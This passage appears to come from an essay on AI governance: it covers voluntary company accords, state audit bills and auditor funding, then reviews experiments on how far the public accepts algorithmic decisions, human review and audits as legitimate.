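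On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and *Forbes* reported. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. If the auditor reports only to the board committee, the public will have to rely on the board's account of the result. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". An official with no legal power over the companies could still choose to embarrass one that ignored its auditor.

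*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes voluntary commitments as the weakest of the six designs it compares, and as the one that actually governs the most capable models. The paper cannot determine whether this oversight is weak because the models are so capable or because the companies designed it that way. Legislation could address the second cause.

Three American state bills take different approaches to outside review of AI. Illinois SB 315 requires outside audits of the largest developers. California's AB 1405, as its sponsor proposed it in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. It would regulate who may inspect without requiring audits. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate a defence if someone sued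 them over harm the model caused.

That defence would have penalised a bad result, since a developer that lost its certificate would also have lost its protection. But it would also have made it harder for an injured person to win compensation because of a private body's finding. An inspector whose findings can weaken third parties' claims needs a clearer mandate than one who only publishes a report.

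Under any of these laws, it matters who pays the auditor. If an auditor has five clients of equal size and one leaves after a harsh report, the auditor loses a fifth of its income. Financial auditors have the same problem. A legislature could reduce it by funding audits through a levy on every developer and letting a public body assign the auditors. It should also decide beforehand what happens after a failed audit, because a company that may keep selling while it fixes the problems has little reason to fix them quickly.

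### What an audit law authorises

A statute that orders an audit gives the auditor authority to enter the company and demand its records. It does not give the company the authority it lacks to set rules for other people, even though an elected legislature has examined the industry and set conditions for it. Similarly, a law that requires a yearly brake test lets a person drive but does not give him authority over anyone else on the road.

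The legitimacy of a company's rules depends largely on who wrote the standard behind them. If the law requires auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, the company has written the standard and can make next year's audit stricter or looser by rewriting the plan. If the legislature forbids models to give serious help with biological weapons, a model that refuses such help is applying a public rule, and the company is roughly like a contractor with clear instructions.

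A legislature could require developers to submit their rules on certain subjects, such as voter targeting, to a regulator that can reject or amend them. If the regulator reviewed them properly, this would give the rules much of the authorisation they lack, but only for people who elect that legislature. A law passed in Springfield, Illinois, can protect a user in Nairobi from a dangerous model, but she had no more say in that law than in the company's own rules.

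Most rules about what a chatbot refuses to do, such as those on torture scenes in novels, don't need a regulator's approval. The case for public rules is strongest where people cannot switch to another service. If a benefits agency uses a commercial model to read claimants' letters, parliament can require that the agency's instructions override the developer's defaults, and that the developer give notice before changing how the model reads medical evidence. Claimants could then complain about the rules to a public official, whichever company supplied the model.

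## What the public accepts as legitimate

Suppose the benefits agency surveys 1,000 claimants, and 700 of them call its model a legitimate way to decide claims. The agency can then expect less resistance to its decisions. If it also asks for reasons, it may learn what claimants value. But their answers cannot show that the agency has a right to refuse anyone benefits, because perceived legitimacy is a belief and all 700 could be wrong.

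Stone and Mittelstadt think public beliefs about legitimacy are especially unreliable for automated systems, partly because of habit, secrecy and an air of objectivity. Being part of a digital platform people already depend on further protects a system from scrutiny, and decisions based on very large datasets tend to look more legitimate. A poll also doesn't show which conditions respondents think the agency has met. They still value public opinion as a rough guide and a source of pressure, citing the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple.

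### Paying for a say

People's willingness to pay can be better evidence of what they accept as legitimate than their answers to a poll. In *Outcomes or participation?*, Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023) gave 98 people in Trento, Italy, nearly all of them students, a tedious task that earned each up to 100 tokens (about €6). The researchers asked participants to pay a tax of 30 tokens but made clear that nobody would check or punish those who paid less.

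The tax would go to public bodies chosen from a list of ten, including the Red Cross, the local hospital, the army and the tax authority. Participants marked the ones they were happy to fund and guessed which three were most popular. They then decided how much tax they would pay under each of four ways of choosing the recipients.

| How the recipients were chosen | Average tax, out of 30 tokens |
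|---|---|
| One recipient drawn at random | 4.3 |
| Everything to the most popular one | 8.2 |
| A half, a third and a sixth to the top three | 10.9 |
| Shares in proportion to support | 11.5 |

Participants also offered between 4 and 5 tokens, on average, to escape the random draw. They seem to have offered most of this to get a result they liked. According to the researchers' model, someone who disliked all three of the recipients she expected to be popular would offer about 1 token, and someone who liked all three would offer about 5. Greater influence did not make up for disliking the recipients. Engel and colleagues conclude that people want a say mainly as a means to outcomes they approve of.

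They also report a small independent effect of having a say, because participants with influence paid more tax even after the researchers adjusted for how many of the expected winners each one liked. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because everyone stated a payment for all four methods, so adjusting for a fixed fact about each participant could not have changed the average difference between the methods. The model predicts that someone who found none of the ten recipients acceptable would pay 4 to 5.5 tokens more if she had a say, but almost everyone accepted the Red Cross or the hospital, so the study included hardly any such people.

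A pilot version suggests the opposite. In the pilot, people without a say had to fund the Red Cross instead of a random recipient, and the charity's popularity masked the effect of participation. Engel described the main experiment in 2026 but mentions only the conclusion that people seek influence to get the outcomes they want.

Other research is mixed. In an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen, which Engel and his co-authors review, some participants had a say in whether to raffle money among the group or give it to charity, and others did not. Only how much they liked the result explained whether they accepted it. But when Peter Esaiasson and colleagues had school classes make a similar choice, pupils rated the procedure fairest when everyone took part directly. *Voice and Punishment*, a World Bank working paper, reports an online experiment in 50 countries in which letting people tell the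 government how to spend money improved their attitudes to paying tax.

These results don't clearly favour inspection, because the participants in Trento wanted outcomes that they themselves approved of, and even a well-tested model may not produce those. A claimant who thinks the agency defines "unable to work" too harshly, for example, has little reason to welcome proof that its model applies the definition accurately.

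### Losing after a fair hearing

The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known defender of the view that procedure matters in its own right. Waldman and Martin, summarising his studies in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, report that people were willing to comply with authorities that had decided against them if they thought the process was fair and had been able to give their side. Engel draws on Tyler's work to argue that people obey most laws mainly because of how officials or courts have treated them or someone close to them.

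Later research on American courts complicates this, because people who disagree with a court's decisions tend to consider the court less legitimate. Procedure is also hard to separate from accuracy. Tyler and Justin Sevier found in 2014 that fair procedures seem legitimate partly because people expect them to produce more accurate results. A claimant may want a hearing as a sign of respect, or because she thinks the agency will otherwise miss her doctor's letter.

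*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether a hearing before a machine has the same effect as one before a human. According to the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023), participants read about a person seeking a refund for a damaged camera, a defendant seeking bail, or a defendant awaiting sentencing for manslaughter. The person always lost. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to understand.

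Participants generally considered the human judge fairer, but giving people a hearing and reasons they could understand narrowed the gap. In some circumstances, participants thought the algorithm no less fair than a human. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that the remaining preference for humans came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the person had been heard. If so, good evidence of accuracy might reduce the preference, though participants in these experiments saw none.

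An easier way to close the gap is to have a human review the algorithm's recommendation. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants that compared sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Human review eliminated the gap overall, even when the reviewer did very little. It closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among some others.

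An agency could apparently make its automated decisions look as fair as a caseworker's by having someone glance at each one, even if that person caught no mistakes. This is worrying for anyone who treats public acceptance as proof of a good procedure.

People seem to prefer substantial human involvement, at least in some settings. *Fair governance with humans and machines* compares four arrangements for policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as fairest and fully automated decisions as least fair. Their beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference.

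### The same budget from politicians and machines

Those experiments concern decisions about particular people or places, but Starke and Lünich, whose work Waldman and Martin discuss, asked about the European Union's whole budget. In April 2019 they divided 572 volunteers from a German online panel into three groups. Each group read a different short description of how the EU would set its annual budget. In one, politicians decided; in another, an AI system decided alone; and in the third, an AI system proposed a budget that politicians then passed.

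On a five-point scale of how far citizens could take part, volunteers gave the politicians only 1.9. They rated the AI system about half a point lower and the combination about a quarter of a point lower. They also rated the AI system's procedure about 0.35 points less fair and appropriate than the politicians', but saw no clear difference between the politicians and the combination.

All three groups saw the same pie chart of the budget, but volunteers agreed with the budget less, again by about 0.35 points, when they read that an AI system had decided it alone. Although the system was described as using all available data to produce the best results, they thought it slightly less likely than the politicians to achieve the EU's goals (3.15 against 3.37).

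This suggests that a promise of good results does not make up for a lack of voice. It doesn't show that proven good results would also fail to make up for it, because the volunteers saw no evidence that the system worked. The panel was also unrepresentative, since only a fifth of those invited produced usable answers and 59% of participants had been through higher education.

Reactions probably also depend on the purpose of a decision. Raviv (2025), in *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, reports that people in national US survey experiments were more willing to accept algorithms for decisions meant to help. An agency can use a benefits model to help people who have missed out on money, or to find people it suspects of fraud.

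### Decisions with a known error rate

Waldman and Martin come closest to testing whether people still accept decision-makers they know make mistakes. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and had 294 of them rate decisions by a computer program and another 305 rate decisions by human officials. The decisions concerned potholes, school funding, police patrols, public health services and parole. Each person read 30 short descriptions, each with an error rate between 10% and 50%, and marked how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate on a scale from −100 to +100 with the numbers hidden.

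| Share of the program's decisions that were wrong | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17.7 |
| 20% | −0.1 |
| 30% | −9.2 |
| 40% | −19.7 |
| 50% | −25.6 |

Acceptance persisted at a 10% error rate but had disappeared by 20%. Each further ten percentage points of error reduced the program's rating by about 11 points and the human officials' by about 15. Participants were thus less forgiving of humans than of the program, the opposite of what is sometimes claimed. Additional errors lowered ratings about as much for potholes as for parole, though participants considered the program less legitimate for parole and health decisions to begin with.

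The program's average rating was 8.9 when the organisation hired a professional to oversee it, −3.9 when the organisation only told citizens about the program, and −26.4 when it did neither. After adjusting for the other details, Waldman and Martin estimated that hiring an overseer raised the rating by 11 points more than notice alone. Participants valued the overseer about as much as a ten-point cut in the error rate, although they had no information about whether she prevented any errors. This fits Ben Green's worry that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. But the descriptions mentioned the overseer after the error rate, so some participants may have assumed that the organisation had hired her to reduce the errors.

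Human officials averaged −8.7, lower than the program with an overseer. In some descriptions, however, the decision relied on people's online browsing, which lowered the officials' ratings nearly three times as much as the program's, so the averages don't show that people would rather face a supervised program than a parole board.

Participants judged decisions about strangers and saw no error rate below 10%, so the results are also weak evidence of how a claimant would react to a model that is 98% accurate but has wrongly refused her. She might well be less forgiving, because people rate algorithms as fairer when the decision goes their way. In one online experiment, the outcome affected ratings more than being told that the algorithm was heavily biased against certain groups.

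### Whether an audit helps

The same two researchers also ran nine surveys on decisions by private companies, such as whom to hire and which insurance claims to pay. In some of the descriptions used in four of these surveys, which had about 2,000 participants in total, an outside firm audited the program for bias every year. In others, the company only told people that a program had made the decision.

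The audit had little effect compared with simple notice, lowering the rating by 3 points in one survey and raising it by 1 to 3 points in the others, on the same 200-point scale. The chance to appeal to a review board raised it by 1 to 8 points. The outcome of the decision had a much larger effect. In a separate survey of 417 people, an unfavourable decision scored 44 points lower than a favourable one. Telling participants that a program had partly relied on race lowered its rating by about 40 points, and an appeal recovered little of that loss.

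This was arguably a poor test of inspection. Participants learned that an audit took place, but not what it found, who could check it, or what would happen if the program failed. "An outside firm audits this system every year" is closer to the certificates that Michael Power criticized than to demonstrated inspection, and people may be right to give it little weight. They might respond better to "inspectors rechecked 1,500 refusals chosen by public draw and found 60 mistakes", or they might respond badly, because, as Engel points out, transparency can damage trust by making occasional mistakes widely known.

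### Trust in chatbots and politicians

In a 2019 survey by the Center for the Governance of Change at Spain's IE University, 25% of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country". Respondents were not told who would build the system or whether anyone could switch it off. Some of those in favour may have been expressing dissatisfaction with their politicians more than trust in AI.

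Surveys that compare trust in AI systems with trust in elected representatives, such as the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, need careful interpretation because trusting a system differs from accepting its authority. Someone can trust a chatbot to explain a tax form and distrust her member of parliament to keep a promise, without wanting the chatbot to set taxes. To measure acceptance of authority, researchers would have to ask people whether they would accept a chatbot's decision that went against them. Online recruitment may also skew the results, because people who answer online questionnaires probably use chatbots more than other people do.

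### What the experiments leave untested

Most of this research predates widespread use of language models. Starke and Lünich's volunteers took part in 2019, and Waldman and Martin's article appeared months before ChatGPT. Participants in both studies read about a computer program or an AI system that produced a decision. A language model that asks a claimant about her illness and writes her a considerate letter might make her feel heard, which would matter a great deal if Tyler is right. The 2026 experiments on judges also concerned an algorithm's decision or recommendation, so they do not settle how people respond to a machine that can hold a conversation.

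The evidence on authorisation and inspection has a bigger gap. Participants in these experiments compared humans with machines, good results with bad ones, and more influence with less. None of the experiments varied both whether an elected body had authorised a system and whether inspectors had shown it to be accurate.

A simple experiment could test whether accuracy makes up for a missing mandate for the public. Half the participants would read that parliament had approved a benefits model, and the other half that a university team had connected it to the payment system without permission. Within each half, some would learn that inspectors had found errors in 2% of refusals, and others in 10%. If participants rated the unauthorised but accurate model as highly as the authorised but inaccurate one, accuracy would have made up for the missing mandate. Adding a version with no inspection would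 show whether publishing a result raises acceptance at all.

To find out whether acceptance survives a mistake, researchers would have to expose participants to one. They could have a model wrongly withhold part of each participant's earnings, then tell everyone about the error but let only some of them appeal. Afterwards they could ask everyone to pay a voluntary tax, as in Trento, and compare what the two groups paid.
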